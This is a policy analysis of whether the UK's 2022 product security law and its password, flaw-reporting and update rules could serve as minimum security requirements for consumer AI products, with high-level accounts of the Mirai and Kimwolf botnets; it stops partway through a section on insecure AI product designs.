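# The UK's Security Law for Consumer Connected Devices as a Model for Minimum Security Rules on Consumer AI Products

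## Why Britain set security rules for connected devices, and what a consumer AI product is

Part 1 of the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 ("the Act") lets British ministers set minimum security requirements for connectable products, which are consumer goods that can connect to the internet or a network. Ministers set three requirements in the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations 2023 ("the Regulations"). Manufacturers may not ship products with passwords that many units share or that an attacker could easily guess, and they must publish a way to report security flaws and the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), a government regulator, enforces the law against manufacturers, importers and retailers.

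The rules have applied since 29 April 2024. Officials wrote them with connected cameras, televisions and baby monitors in mind. Shops now also sell toys that hold conversations and speakers that pass questions to a language model, and people install software agents that act on their behalf. Could short, compulsory rules that are the same for every maker cover these products too? The answer depends on why ministers thought the rules for devices had to be compulsory, and on what an AI product consists of.

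The Act did not put a security label on devices, though many people believe it did. A product must come with a statement of compliance, in which the maker declares that it believes it has met the rules. Under the official guidance for businesses, *Regulations: consumer connectable product security*, this statement can be digital, so a buyer may never notice it. The confusion is understandable because a compulsory label was the government's preferred option in 2019, before it changed course (Chen and Urquhart, 2021, *They're all about pushing the products and shiny things rather than fundamental security*), and the Regulations now treat products that carry certain Japanese or Singaporean labels as compliant.

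### The case for a compulsory minimum

Engineers long treated insecurity as a technical problem. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, argued that bad incentives explain at least as much of it. The best-known of these incentives arises when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not, which Akerlof (1970) modelled in *The Market for "Lemons"* using used cars. In his model, cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality x at x, and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot see x. At a price p, owners offer only the cars worth p or less to them, so the average quality of those cars is at most p/2. A buyer therefore values a car on offer at no more than 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. This is true at every price, so nobody buys anything.

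Akerlof chose cars because they are easy to picture, and real markets seldom collapse so completely. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) applies his milder result, that bad goods drive out good ones, to software. Buyers have no reason to believe a vendor's claims about security, so they will not pay extra for it, and vendors have little reason to spend on it. Often the vendor does not know how secure its software is either. Customers also reward firms for new features and for being first to market, so it is sensible for a firm to "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

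In an invented example, two firms sell home cameras that look alike. Each camera costs £30 to make, and one firm spends another £2 per camera on security. Buyers would pay £40 for an insecure camera and £45 for a secure one, but they cannot tell which is which. Knowing only that half the cameras on sale are secure, they will pay up to £42.50 for either. The careful firm therefore earns £2 less per sale than its rival, so it stops spending the £2. Once buyers learn that no camera is secure, they will pay only £40. Each buyer then goes without security that they value at £5 and that would have cost £2 to provide.

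Akerlof listed ways that markets cope with hidden quality, including guarantees, brand names that customers can punish by shopping elsewhere, and licences such as those held by doctors and barbers. Guarantees and brand names work only if buyers eventually find out that a product was bad. The owner of a bad used car soon does, but a hijacked camera often keeps working normally, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) pointed out in the bill's impact assessment, *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021). Its owner therefore sees no reason to complain or switch brands. A security baseline, which is closer to licensing, avoids this problem by setting a short list of minimum requirements that every product in a class must meet before sale.

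There is decent evidence that buyers lack information about security more than they lack interest in it. In a survey cited by DCMS, 72% of the people who left security out of their top four considerations when buying a smart device said they expected it to be built in already. When the consumer group Which? examined 253 connected products between October 2019 and January 2021, it found clear information about how long they would receive updates for only four.

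People also say they would pay more for security. *What is security worth to consumers?* (Blythe, Johnson and Manning, 2020) asked 971 British adults how much more they would pay for a device that suffered 50% or 90% fewer security incidents. On average, they offered about £64 more for a £160 camera and £25 more for a £40 router. These sums are hard to take literally, because respondents did not offer significantly more for the 90% improvement than for the 50% one, and those who had just finished a task about device security offered £78 extra for the safer camera, compared with £53 from those who had not. *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, 2023) gave its 180 participants a reason to answer honestly, and still found them willing to pay a premium when a label set out a device's protections. The demand is therefore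 probably real, though smaller than the survey suggests.

Taken alone, this is an argument for better information, which a label might supply, but a label cannot fix harm to other people. Anderson and Moore compare network insecurity to air pollution and traffic congestion because people who connect insecure machines do not bear the full consequences. They credit the economist Hal Varian with an early version of this point, which he made about antivirus software in 2000. A sensible person might spend $20 to keep a virus from wiping a hard disk, but nothing to stop the same computer from joining an attack on Microsoft's website.

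In October 2016, attackers used the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked cameras and other devices, to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and Twitter, Netflix and PayPal went offline. Researchers at the University of California, whose figures DCMS reproduced, estimated that the attack cost the owners of the hijacked devices about $115,000 in electricity and bandwidth. DCMS gives two counts of those devices, about 100,000 and about 600,000, so the average cost per device was either a little over a dollar or about 19 cents. Few people would pay £2 to avoid that. The estimate excludes other ways an intruder can hurt the owner, such as watching through the camera. Dyn lost about 8% of the web domains that had relied on it.

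Even if the boxes of the two cameras stated truthfully whether each camera was secure, a buyer who valued security at £1 would not choose the secure one, because it costs £2 more. Its security would also have spared strangers an expected £6 of damage, so everyone together ends up £5 worse off. A compulsory minimum makes every firm spend the £2, so no firm can undercut another by skipping it. Some manufacturers seem to agree. Many of those that responded to the government's consultations said they would rather face regulation than compete on security, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law (2024), a policy group whose members took part in the process.

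The size of the benefit from a minimum is uncertain. DCMS estimated that the three rules would bring about £7.0 billion in benefits over ten years, against costs of £212 million. The benefit figure assumes the rules would halve the number of cyber crime incidents, and the department's range for the net gain ran from £379 million to £16.4 billion. The central figure therefore deserves little weight, though even the bottom of the range supports having the rules.

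Even with a legal minimum, a maker that does far more than the law requires still struggles to prove it to buyers. The Regulations partly address this problem. Only the password rule dictates how the product itself must work, while the other two rules require makers to publish information. The rule on updates sets no minimum number of years, but the maker must commit to an end date, which buyers can compare with a rival's.

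### Device, app, cloud and model

A connected product usually includes more than the physical device. DCMS counted "associated services" as part of the product, meaning the digital services it needs to work as its maker intends, such as mobile apps and cloud storage. An AI-enabled device, a physical product whose functions depend on an AI model, often also relies on a model that runs on another company's computers. It is unclear from the 2021 definition whether that model is also an associated service.

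Suppose a child asks a talking toy why the sky is dark at night. The toy's microphone records the question, and its software sends the recording over the home Wi-Fi to the maker's cloud service, which runs on computers the maker owns or rents. Software there turns the speech into text and adds standing instructions, such as to use simple words and stay in character, and perhaps some of the earlier conversation. It sends this text to the model provider, the company that runs the AI model, along with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the toy maker's account and gives it access. The model produces a reply, the maker's cloud service turns it into speech, and the toy plays it.

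A parent uses the phone app, which is outside this loop, to connect the toy to the Wi-Fi, open an account, set limits and perhaps read what the child has been saying. Most of those settings go to the cloud service, which applies them to the toy. Some devices recognise speech or run a small model themselves, but relying on the cloud is common because large models need far more computing power than a cheap device has.

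Commands travel the same way as conversation. If someone asks a smart speaker to unlock the front door, the model may return a structured instruction instead of a sentence. The speaker maker's cloud service then carries it out by contacting the company that runs the lock. Anyone who takes over that cloud service or can influence what the model returns can therefore operate devices in the house without touching the speaker.

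Responsibility is therefore hard to assign. Chen and Urquhart, who interviewed 13 specialists in connected devices, say that control over a smart-home product is spread among system designers, component suppliers, the manufacturer and the user. In a frictionless market, they observe, these parties would agree that whoever could reduce a risk at the lowest cost would do so and the others would pay. Real markets for smart devices have not worked like that. If the toy uses a rented model, the model's provider is another party, and it may be able to change or withdraw the model without any contact with the toy's users.

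The weak point can be anywhere along the chain. In 2017 and 2018 researchers found a series of flaws in children's smart watches. The security firm Pen Test Partners traced the fault in one brand to the web service behind the watch, which exposed the linked phone number and the watch's location. A parent could not have found this fault by inspecting the watch. The firm could not reach the manufacturer to report it, and went on to find similar flaws in other models, probably from the same factory, which had around a million users in total.

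The hidden-quality problem gets worse when the toy maker rents its model, because two buyers then face it. The parent cannot see which model answers the child or where the recordings end up. The toy maker may know little more about the security of the model than the parent knows about the toy.

### Four example products

Consumer AI products are AI-enabled devices or AI assistants, and a few are both. An AI assistant is a service built on a language model that answers requests and may act for the user through other software. Four imagined products, each typical of its kind, cover most of the range.

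| Product | What the customer gets | Who runs the model | What it can do besides talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart speaker with a cloud AI assistant | A speaker, a phone app and an account | The speaker's maker | Play music, place orders, operate lights and locks |
| Talking toy | A toy and an app for parents | A model provider that the toy maker pays | Very little, though it records a child's voice |
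| Chatbot | An account, which the customer uses in a browser or phone app | The company that offers the chatbot | Search the web, read files that the user uploads |
| Laptop agent | A program that the user installs | A model provider, often through the user's own API key | Open and change files, send messages, run other programs |

The hidden-quality argument applies to all four, since no customer can judge the security of any of them by looking. The argument from harm to strangers applies more to some than to others. Someone who breaks into a chatbot account mostly gets the account holder's own conversations and files, which usually harms only that person. The speaker and the toy sit on a home network like any other device, and an attacker could recruit either into a botnet whether or not it contained any AI. The laptop agent poses the greatest risk to outsiders because it can send messages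 and run programs under its owner's name. An attacker who gains control of it can use it to reach other people, and the owner may notice as little as the owner of a hijacked camera does. The economic case for a compulsory minimum is therefore perhaps strongest for the agent. But the agent is supplied as software without a device, and the Act gives ministers power over connectable products.

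## Which products the Act covers, and which AI products fall outside it

The three security rules apply to a product only if it can connect to the internet or a network, a business supplies it new to UK consumers, and no exemption covers it. An AI product can fail any of these conditions. Even if a device meets them all, the rules might not apply to the assistant that runs on it, because each rule covers a different set of software.

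### Connection, supply and exemptions

Under section 5 of the Act, a product is internet-connectable if it can send and receive data over the internet using the Internet Protocol suite, the standard rules computers use to exchange data. Only the capability matters, so a speaker with Wi-Fi counts even if its owner never connects it.

The Act can also cover a product that cannot reach the internet by itself, if the product is network-connectable. A product qualifies if it can use an internet protocol to connect directly to an internet-connectable product, as a camera might when it sends pictures to a hub in the same house. A product that uses another kind of connection, such as Bluetooth, qualifies only if it can connect directly to an internet-connectable product and can also connect to at least two products at the same time.

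This leaves a gap for AI toys. Suppose a talking toy has no Wi-Fi and can connect by Bluetooth to only one phone at a time. An app on the phone sends the child's question to the model and returns the answer. The child has the same conversation as with a Wi-Fi toy, but none of the rules apply because this toy is not network-connectable. A wireless keyboard with a plug-in receiver, however, can count as network-connectable under a special provision for computer accessories. It is hard to say how many toys fall outside the rules this way, because many Bluetooth chips can hold several connections at once, and the Act does not specify whether a product is still "capable" of something its maker has turned off in software.

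Section 54 limits the rules to products that are available to UK consumers and that no manufacturer, importer or retailer has already supplied to a customer. This excludes second-hand goods, but goods reconditioned by the manufacturer are still covered. The rules also cover units sold to businesses if identical units are on sale to consumers. Section 55 counts gifts, prizes and barter as supply, as well as hire if the manufacturer hires the product out. An AI company that gave or rented its own speaker to new subscribers would therefore have to follow the rules.

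Schedule 3 to the Regulations then exempts:

- desktop computers, laptops, and tablets that cannot connect to a cellular network
- medical devices
- charge points for electric vehicles, which have their own regulations
- smart meter products that a licensed company supplies and that have passed a government-backed security scheme
- road, farm and forestry vehicles in Great Britain, which ministers added in February 2025
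- products supplied in Northern Ireland to which certain EU product laws apply

Most of these exemptions avoid regulating the same product twice, the main reason DCMS gave for them in its official commentary on the Act, *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022). That reason fits computers poorly, since the department's examples of double regulation were smart meters, charge points and medical devices, and it acknowledged that general product safety law set no minimum security requirements.

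The exemption for computers does not cover those designed exclusively for children under 14. Under the Regulations, whether a computer falls into this group depends on what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions or in its advertising. A tablet with an AI tutor, marketed only for eight-year-olds, must meet the rules. The same tablet would be exempt if it had no cellular connection and the maker advertised it for the whole family. The medical exemption does not cover a smartwatch merely because it can run medical software.

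Schedule 3 exempts desktop computers but does not define the term. A small box sold to run an AI agent at home might therefore be exempt as a desktop computer or covered as a smart-home hub.

### Which software each rule covers

Much of an AI product runs outside the device, so Schedule 1 to the Regulations matters as much as the exemptions. It lists which parts of a product each rule covers.

| Part of the product | Passwords | Reporting security flaws | Support period |
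|---|---|---|---|
| The device's hardware | Covered, except in its factory default state | Covered | Covered if it can receive security updates |
| Software already on the device when the customer gets it | Covered, except in the device's factory default state | Covered | Covered if it can receive security updates |
| Software that the customer must install on the device for it to work as intended | Covered | Covered | Covered if it can receive security updates |
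| Other software used with the device, such as a phone app or a cloud service | Not covered | Covered, whoever developed it, unless the device is a smartphone or cellular tablet | Covered if a manufacturer of the device developed it or had it developed, and it can receive security updates, unless the device is a smartphone or cellular tablet |

The category of software that the customer must install is narrow. The software has to go on the product itself, so a phone app that controls a speaker does not qualify, even if it is essential. The wording also refers to software needed for "all" of the product's intended purposes, which probably excludes an add-on that only one feature needs. Both kinds of software fall into the last row of the table.

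The last row depends on the maker's intended purposes, which again are those the maker states on the label, in the instructions or in its advertising. If a company advertises a speaker that answers questions, answering questions is an intended purpose, and the cloud assistant is software used for that purpose.

The exception for smartphones and cellular tablets may exist because running apps is one of a phone's purposes. Without the exception, a phone maker would arguably have to take reports about security flaws in every app its customers download.

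The last row also largely settles whether a model run by another company counts, which the government's 2021 definition of a product left open. It counts for reporting flaws, so a toy maker that rents a model must publish a contact for reports about flaws in that model as well as in the toy. It usually does not count for support periods, because a company that rents a general-purpose model neither developed it nor had it developed. The toy maker could promise updates for the toy until 2030 without making any promise about the model, even though the toy is nearly useless without it. The support-period rule might cover a version of the model that the provider built specially for the toy maker.

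The Regulations do not define "software", so a maker could argue that a model is a file of numbers rather than software. This argument seems weak, since a model needs a program to run it, and that program is certainly software.

### Classifying the four example products

The Act clearly covers the smart speaker because it connects to the internet, consumers buy it new, and no exemption applies. All three rules cover the speaker and the software on it. The reporting rule also covers the phone app, the cloud service and the model, but the password rule does not. Because the speaker's maker runs its own model, the support rule covers them too if they can receive security updates.

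The talking toy passes the same tests if it has Wi-Fi. It differs in using a rented model, which the reporting rule covers but the support rule probably does not. Without Wi-Fi, the whole toy may be outside the Act, as the Bluetooth example shows.

A chatbot that people use in a browser is almost certainly not a "product" under the Act, since its customer gets an account and no device. The Act never defines the word, and section 5 read on its own might include a chatbot, because software can send and receive data over the internet. But other sections strongly suggest that a product is a physical object. Section 55 has provisions on selling a product as scrap and on installing one in a building, which make no sense for a web service, and section 2 distinguishes a product from the software installed on it. In its notes, DCMS likewise describes software as something that a requirement may apply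 to "in addition to a physical device". The notes are not part of the Act, and Parliament did not endorse them, but the Act's text is clear enough without them.

Many people use a chatbot on a phone, however, and smartphones are covered. If the assistant was on the phone when the customer bought it, all three rules apply to it as pre-installed software. None of them apply if the customer downloaded it later, because it was not pre-installed, the phone works without it, and the exception for smartphones removes the only other category it could belong to. The rules can therefore cover an assistant on one person's phone but not the same assistant, with the same code and flaws, on another's.

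Even an assistant pre-installed on a smartphone is only partly covered. The rules apply to the software on the phone, but the model in the cloud is "other software used with the device", which the smartphone exception excludes. A company that offers the same assistant, running on the same model, through both its speaker and its phone must accept reports of flaws in the model only because it sells the speaker.

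Assistants added by an update after the sale are harder to classify. They were not on the phone at the point of supply, but they may be part of an operating system that was. The Regulations do not specify which fact decides whether they are covered. The answer could affect many people, because phone makers can add AI features to handsets already in use.

The laptop agent is the furthest outside the Act's scope because it is software with no device of its own, and the laptop it runs on is exempt. Preinstalling the agent would not change this unless the laptop was designed exclusively for young children. A cellular tablet would be covered, but an agent downloaded onto it would not.

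The Act can apply to an AI agent in one indirect way. If a company sells a smart lock and advertises that customers can operate it through a particular agent, operating the lock this way is an intended purpose. The agent is then software used in connection with that purpose, so the lock's maker must provide a contact for reports about flaws in the agent. The agent's own developer still has no duty, so the Act barely regulates the product that perhaps most needs a compulsory minimum.

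### What ministers could change without a new Act

Some of these gaps come from the Regulations rather than the Act, so ministers could close them. Section 2(3) of the Act allows a security requirement to refer to software used to operate a product, software that a person uses with it, and software used to provide a service through it. This applies whether or not the software is on the device, and regardless of who supplies it. A language model that answers questions through a speaker, a toy or a phone easily fits this description.

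The simplest change would be to narrow the smartphone exception so that the reporting rule covered downloaded AI assistants but not every other app. Parliament might not need to vote on this. New requirements normally need the approval of both Houses, but regulations that only vary the description of the software or products concerned can use the negative procedure, under which they become law unless either House objects. Bringing downloaded assistants under the support rule would need a further amendment, because that rule covers other software only if a manufacturer of the device developed it or had it developed.

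Ministers could also end the exemption for laptops. Under section 6, they can use the negative procedure to vary the description of an exempt product, although whether deleting laptops from the list counts as a variation is debatable.

Ministers could also write new rules for AI. They could require a speaker's maker to ensure that any assistant available through the speaker asks for confirmation before unlocking a door. They could require a toy maker to test its model against prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions contained in text it reads. Section 2(4) allows duties that continue after the sale, so the toy maker might have to repeat the test whenever it changed models. Compulsory testing would be consistent with DCMS's expectation that some future requirements would prescribe how makers must check their products.

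A requirement made under this power must protect or enhance the security of connectable products or of the people who use them. A rule requiring protection against prompt injection meets that condition. A rule against bad medical advice, or against toys that encourage children to become too attached to them, probably does not, because a product can cause these harms while working exactly as its maker intended.

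The more serious limit is that a requirement can bind only "relevant persons", whom section 7 defines as the manufacturers, importers and distributors of the product, even though it can refer to anyone's software. Supplying the model that a toy uses to answer questions does not make a company any of these. A model provider would become a manufacturer if it sold a toy or speaker under its own name, even one that another company built, but its duties would then come from selling the device.

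Section 2(3) is a good tool for AI that comes with a device but a poor one for AI that the user adds. A toy maker chooses and pays its model provider, so it can negotiate security terms or switch providers, though a small firm may have to accept the provider's standard terms. A phone maker may have no contract with the company behind a chatbot that its customers download. If ministers made the phone maker responsible for that chatbot's resistance to prompt injection, its only practical way to comply might be to block the app. The problem is worse for laptop agents, because people can install programs on most laptops without going through the maker's app store.

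Ministers can use regulations to change the exemptions, but not to make a chatbot count as a product, because Parliament fixed the basic definition in sections 4 and 5. A rule that applied to AI services directly, regardless of the device, would need other legislation. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also covers software sold without a device.

### The wider powers in the 2025 Act

A later law, the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, could bind model providers in some cases. It has been in force since 21 July 2025 and lets ministers regulate almost any product sold in the UK. It too defines a product as a tangible item (Jones Day, *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill Receives Royal Assent*, 2025), so it doesn't cover a chatbot on its own. But section 2 of the 2025 Act lets ministers set requirements for a product's "intangible" components, including software. The law firm Burges Salmon,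 in *Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025*, interprets this to include digital elements "associated with" a product as well as those embedded in it.

Ministers can also bind a longer list of people, including installers, online marketplaces and "any other person carrying out activities in relation to a product". That last category arguably covers a company whose model supplies every word a toy speaks. If so, ministers could impose requirements on the model provider itself, which they cannot do under the 2022 Act.

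The 2025 Act does not exclude laptops either. *A new dawn* (Popat, Dilworth and Maxwell, 2025) lists its exclusions, which include food, aircraft, medicines and medical devices, but not computers. An AI agent that came with a laptop could count as one of its components. It is less clear whether an agent that the owner downloaded a month later would count, though ministers can also regulate "the use of products", which might cover it.

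The 2025 Act's weakness is that Parliament wrote it for safety rather than security. Its central power is to reduce the risks that products present. According to a written statement to Parliament by the business minister Justin Madders (2025), a product presents a risk if, in intended or reasonably foreseeable conditions, it could endanger people's health or safety, domestic animals or property, or could cause or be affected by electromagnetic disturbance. Property includes the "operability of other products".

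A speaker that lets a burglar unlock the front door would clearly present a risk under this definition. A speaker that attackers could add to a botnet and use to take other people's devices offline probably would too. A toy that leaked recordings of a child is a harder case, because the immediate harm is to privacy. Ministers might argue that the leak endangers the child's health, which the *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill*, as amended in the House of Lords, defined to include mental health. They could also use a separate power to ensure that products operate "efficiently or effectively". Under the 2022 Act they would need neither, because one of its stated purposes is to protect the security of a product's users.

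These powers have no effect until ministers make regulations, and ministers must consult before making them. The government's guidance page *Product safety and metrology regulatory changes UKCA and CE regimes* lists adapting to AI among the things the 2025 Act makes possible. In January 2026, however, the law firm CMS reported in *Office for Product Safety and Standards* (2026) that businesses were still waiting for draft regulations. The plan it described as already under way was for online marketplaces.

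The definition of a product may change first in product liability law, which determines who pays when a defective product causes harm. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed in *Product liability* (2026) that AI systems should count as products however people receive them, and that a download should count as supply. A chatbot would then be a product. The proposals, which are open for consultation until 14 January 2027, would not extend the three security rules because they only concern liability. But the government intends to build on the Commission's work. It promised in the October 2026 budget to consult in 2027 on insecure technology and on who should be liable for cyber breaches, according to *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026). The government has not yet said whether it is considering new duties for software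 companies, a right for victims to sue them, or both.

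## The ban on default passwords, and open access to AI products

The password rule responds to attacks in which malware logs in to devices with their default passwords. The Mirai botnet, which took Dyn offline in 2016, grew this way.

### How Mirai spread

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, describes how Mirai spread, based on source code that its alleged author had posted on a hacking forum. An infected device picked internet addresses at random and checked whether they accepted Telnet connections, an old way to control a computer remotely by typing commands. If one did, the device tried ten username and password pairs, drawn at random from a list of 62. When a pair worked, it sent the address and login to the attackers' server. A separate program then logged in, identified the type of device and installed the malware, and the newly infected device began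 scanning too.

Many of the passwords on the list were factory settings for particular products, such as "xc3511" for a Chinese video recorder and "1111" for a Xerox printer. If Mirai was equally likely to try any of the 62 username and password pairs, a device with one of these logins had about a one in six chance of being infected each time it was targeted. Thousands of infected devices were scanning, so a device that escaped once was soon targeted again. Mirai infected about 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours.

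To measure the botnet, the researchers monitored 4.7 million internet addresses for seven months and recognised Mirai's scans by a quirk in its code. They counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour, because home devices often change address and counting addresses would have given far too high a total. By this measure, Mirai held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016 and peaked at 600,000 in late November. The two counts that DCMS gave for the attack on Dyn probably measure different things. Dyn supplied the researchers with about 107,500 addresses from the attack, while 600,000 was the botnet's peak size a month later.

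That peak came from a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage customers' routers, not from factory passwords. A new variant began to exploit the flaw on 26 November. *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, by Bursztein, who worked on the study, reports that the variant knocked 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers offline. A ban on shared passwords would have prevented the original outbreak but not this attack.

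A ban in Britain alone would also have protected few of the devices directly. The UK was not among the ten countries with the most infections on 21 September 2016, and Argentina, in tenth place, had only 2.2% of them. But Antonakakis and colleagues found that the design decisions of a handful of manufacturers strongly influenced which devices Mirai captured. If British law led a few such companies to change the products they sell everywhere, it could protect many more devices than those in Britain.

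### What the rule requires

Under the Regulations, a password must be unique to each unit or chosen by the user. A unique password must not come from a counter or public information, or be easy to guess. The maker may derive it from a serial number only using encryption or a keyed hash that meets good industry practice. The table applies these tests to an invented camera with the serial number HC-004217.

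| How the camera gets its password | Password | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The maker uses one password for every unit | admin | No, because units share it |
| The maker adds a counter to a word | camera4217 | No, because only the counter changes |
| The maker reverses the digits of the serial number | 712400 | No, because it comes from the serial number |
| The maker runs the serial number through an ordinary hash function | 9f3a61c2 | No, because the method uses no secret |
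| The maker runs the serial number and a secret key through a keyed hash function | 5be07d14 | Yes, if the method meets good industry practice |
| The maker generates random characters for each unit | q7m2x9tk | Yes |
| The owner chooses it during setup | 123456 | Yes |

The ordinary hash is the least obvious failure. A hash function turns any text into a string that looks random, but anyone who runs the same function on the same text gets the same string. If the maker has numbered 50,000 cameras in order, an attacker who knows the method needs at most 50,000 guesses, or only one if the camera reveals its serial number to anyone who connects.

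A random password of eight lower-case letters and digits has 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible values. Malware that made ten guesses per device, as Mirai did, would guess the password of about one device in 280 billion. A password generated with a keyed hash can be nearly as hard to guess, but its security depends on a single secret key. If the maker stores that key in the camera's software, anyone who extracts it can calculate the password of every camera.

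The case in the last row of the table passes because the rule restricts guessable passwords only when the maker sets them. An owner may choose "123456", which was on Mirai's list. Because people tend to pick weak passwords, Bursztein recommends that devices also limit how quickly someone can try logins, which the British rule doesn't require.

The rule has another gap before the owner sets up the device. It does not apply to the hardware or its pre-installed software in the "factory default state", which means after final assembly or a factory reset. This lets a maker print a shared setup password in the manual, as long as the owner has to replace it. But the Regulations do not specify when a product leaves this state. If a camera connected to the internet with the password "admin" before its owner finished setup, Mirai could infect it, and the maker could still argue that it had followed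 the rule.

The rule's definition of a password also excludes cryptographic keys, API keys, and the PINs that pair devices over systems such as Bluetooth. These exclusions hardly mattered for a camera in 2016, but they matter more for AI products, which often need an API key to reach their model.

### How common default passwords are now

Shared passwords seem to be rare on popular devices. In *Am I Just Dumb?*, van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026) studied six products from Amazon's bestseller lists, including a smart plug, a printer, an indoor camera and an Echo Dot speaker. For each one, they searched the device, its app, its manual and 13 other sources for the kind of default password that official security advice tells people to change, and found none. The printer came with a PIN, but each unit had a different one, on a label behind the cartridge door. The camera had an optional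 local account, which stayed off until the owner created a password for it.

The researchers then gave 28 people in the Netherlands the official advice and asked each of them to follow it on three of the devices. In 50 of the 84 attempts, participants ended at the password for an online account. In 33 they found no password setting, and in one they reached the printer's PIN. In 49 of those 50 attempts, the participant believed they had followed the advice. Nobody concluded that the device might have no default password, although the researchers had warned them that some settings might not apply. Participants searched on the Echo Dot for almost ten minutes on average, and 13 of the 14 found nothing.

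This is a good argument for putting the duty on makers, since most owners cannot tell whether they have a default password, let alone change it. It also shows how much now depends on the online account, which the password rule does not cover because it belongs to a cloud service.

An older figure comes from a 2019 survey of manuals and support pages by Blythe, Sombatruang and Johnson, which van Harten and colleagues cite. The researchers looked for documentation on 270 devices and found it for 170. Eight of those 170 (4.7%) came with a default password, according to their makers. The true share may have been higher, since a manual can omit a default password. Default passwords were most common among smart TVs, which the 2026 study did not include.

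Neither study can show whether the Act worked. The survey predates it by several years. The 2026 study covered six bestselling devices bought in another country and did not compare them with older models. Bestsellers may also be more secure than the cheap, obscure products that cause many of the problems. Makers also had other reasons to change. ETSI EN 303 645, the European standard from which the three UK rules come, already required unique or user-chosen passwords in 2020. Australia now has a matching rule for devices made after 4 March 2026, according to guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020, since updated). A fair test would compare similar products on sale in Britain before and after April 2024 with products in a country that had no such rule.

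### Botnets that need no password

The Regulations state what passwords "must be", but they do not require a product to have one. On the most natural reading, a camera that accepts commands from anyone without a password therefore complies with the password rule, even though a camera with the password "admin" does not.

A maker could still break the rule if its device asks for a password but accepts a blank one. Mirai's list included a blank password for one brand of camera, and a regulator could reasonably treat this as a password that every unit shared. A device that never asks for a login is harder to describe as having a password, so the rule probably doesn't cover it, even though it is just as open as one that accepts a blank password.

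Attackers have already made heavy use of devices that don't require a password. In January 2026 Krebs on Security (2026), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, described a botnet called Kimwolf. The security firm Synthient estimated that it contained more than 2 million devices, over three times Mirai's peak, while another firm, XLab, estimated at least 1.8 million. About two-thirds were Android TV boxes with no authentication. Shoppers could buy such boxes for $40 to $400 through Amazon, Walmart and other large websites.

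Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage, bought several of the models that appeared most often in the botnet. Nearly all had left the factory with Android Debug Bridge, a tool engineers use to control and update devices during manufacturing and testing, still running. While it is on, the box accepts connections from anything on the same network without a password, and an intruder can take full control with a single command.

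A home router normally keeps strangers off that network. Kimwolf's operators got past it by using residential proxies, services that send customers' internet traffic through phones or TV boxes in other people's homes. These devices run the proxy software, often without their owners' knowledge. The proxy companies usually blocked requests to other devices in the home, but the attackers evaded the block by using domain names that pointed to those devices' local addresses. They could then find TV boxes with the debugging tool switched on and install their malware.

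Brundage watched the botnet recover from a takedown of its control servers, growing from almost nothing to 2 million devices in a couple of days. IPIDEA, the proxy company whose network the attackers had used, has since fixed the flaw, and American authorities and their partners seized more of the control servers in March 2026. In February 2026, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a version of the malware that no longer contained any code for guessing passwords. Separate programs now install it, still mainly through the open debugging tool.

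Other botnets are built without breaking into devices. BadBox 2.0 infected more than 10 million Android devices, according to Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025). Some left the factory with the malware, some downloaded it at first startup, and others got it from unofficial app stores (Claremont Graduate University, 2025). Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) blames a manufacturer, Videostrong, for deliberately putting a backdoor on more than 1.3 million TV boxes and selling access to criminals. Other industry experts reached the same conclusion, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). Three weeks after that takedown, Zorz's *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (2026) reported another such operation.

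No password rule can stop a maker from infecting its own products, but a rule could have addressed the open debugging tool, a simple design fault like the ones Mirai exploited. The ban on default passwords is still worth keeping, because malware that guesses factory passwords is easy to write and would work again on any popular device that had them. But a modern minimum standard also needs to require a login where one is missing.

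### Three ways to leave an AI product open

The missing login is probably the more important problem for AI products too, because their developers often assume that only the owner or the maker's own software will connect. Three hypothetical designs, based on the laptop agent, smart speaker and talking toy described earlier, show where the current rule falls short.

Suppose the laptop agent has a control page that lets its owner give it tasks from a phone. The page has no login because the developer expected only the owner's devices to reach it. Anyone else who reaches it can tell the agent to read files, send messages or run programs. The owner might expose the page to the internet by changing one setting. Kimwolf's methods show that even a page reachable only from inside the home may not be safe.

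Even a page that accepts connections only from the same laptop can be at risk. The Superbox, a popular TV box, accepted connections to its debugging tool only from the box itself. But it also ran proxy software, and a researcher told Krebs on Security that an attacker's commands could arrive through the proxy and appear to come from the box. An agent that trusts every program on its owner's laptop is exposed to the same risk.

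The password rule would not prohibit the open control page, for two reasons. The agent is software on an exempt laptop, so the rule does not apply to it. If ministers ended the exemption and extended the rule to software that owners install themselves, the agent would still comply, because it has no password. Similarly, even if the Act covered a small box that ran a language model at home and answered every request it received, the password rule would not require the box to check who sent each request.

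The second design is a smart speaker that contacts a model provider directly, using an API key stored in its software. Every speaker contains the same key. Someone who buys one speaker and extracts the key can send requests to the model at the speaker maker's expense. If the key also gives access to stored conversations, they can read what other customers have said.

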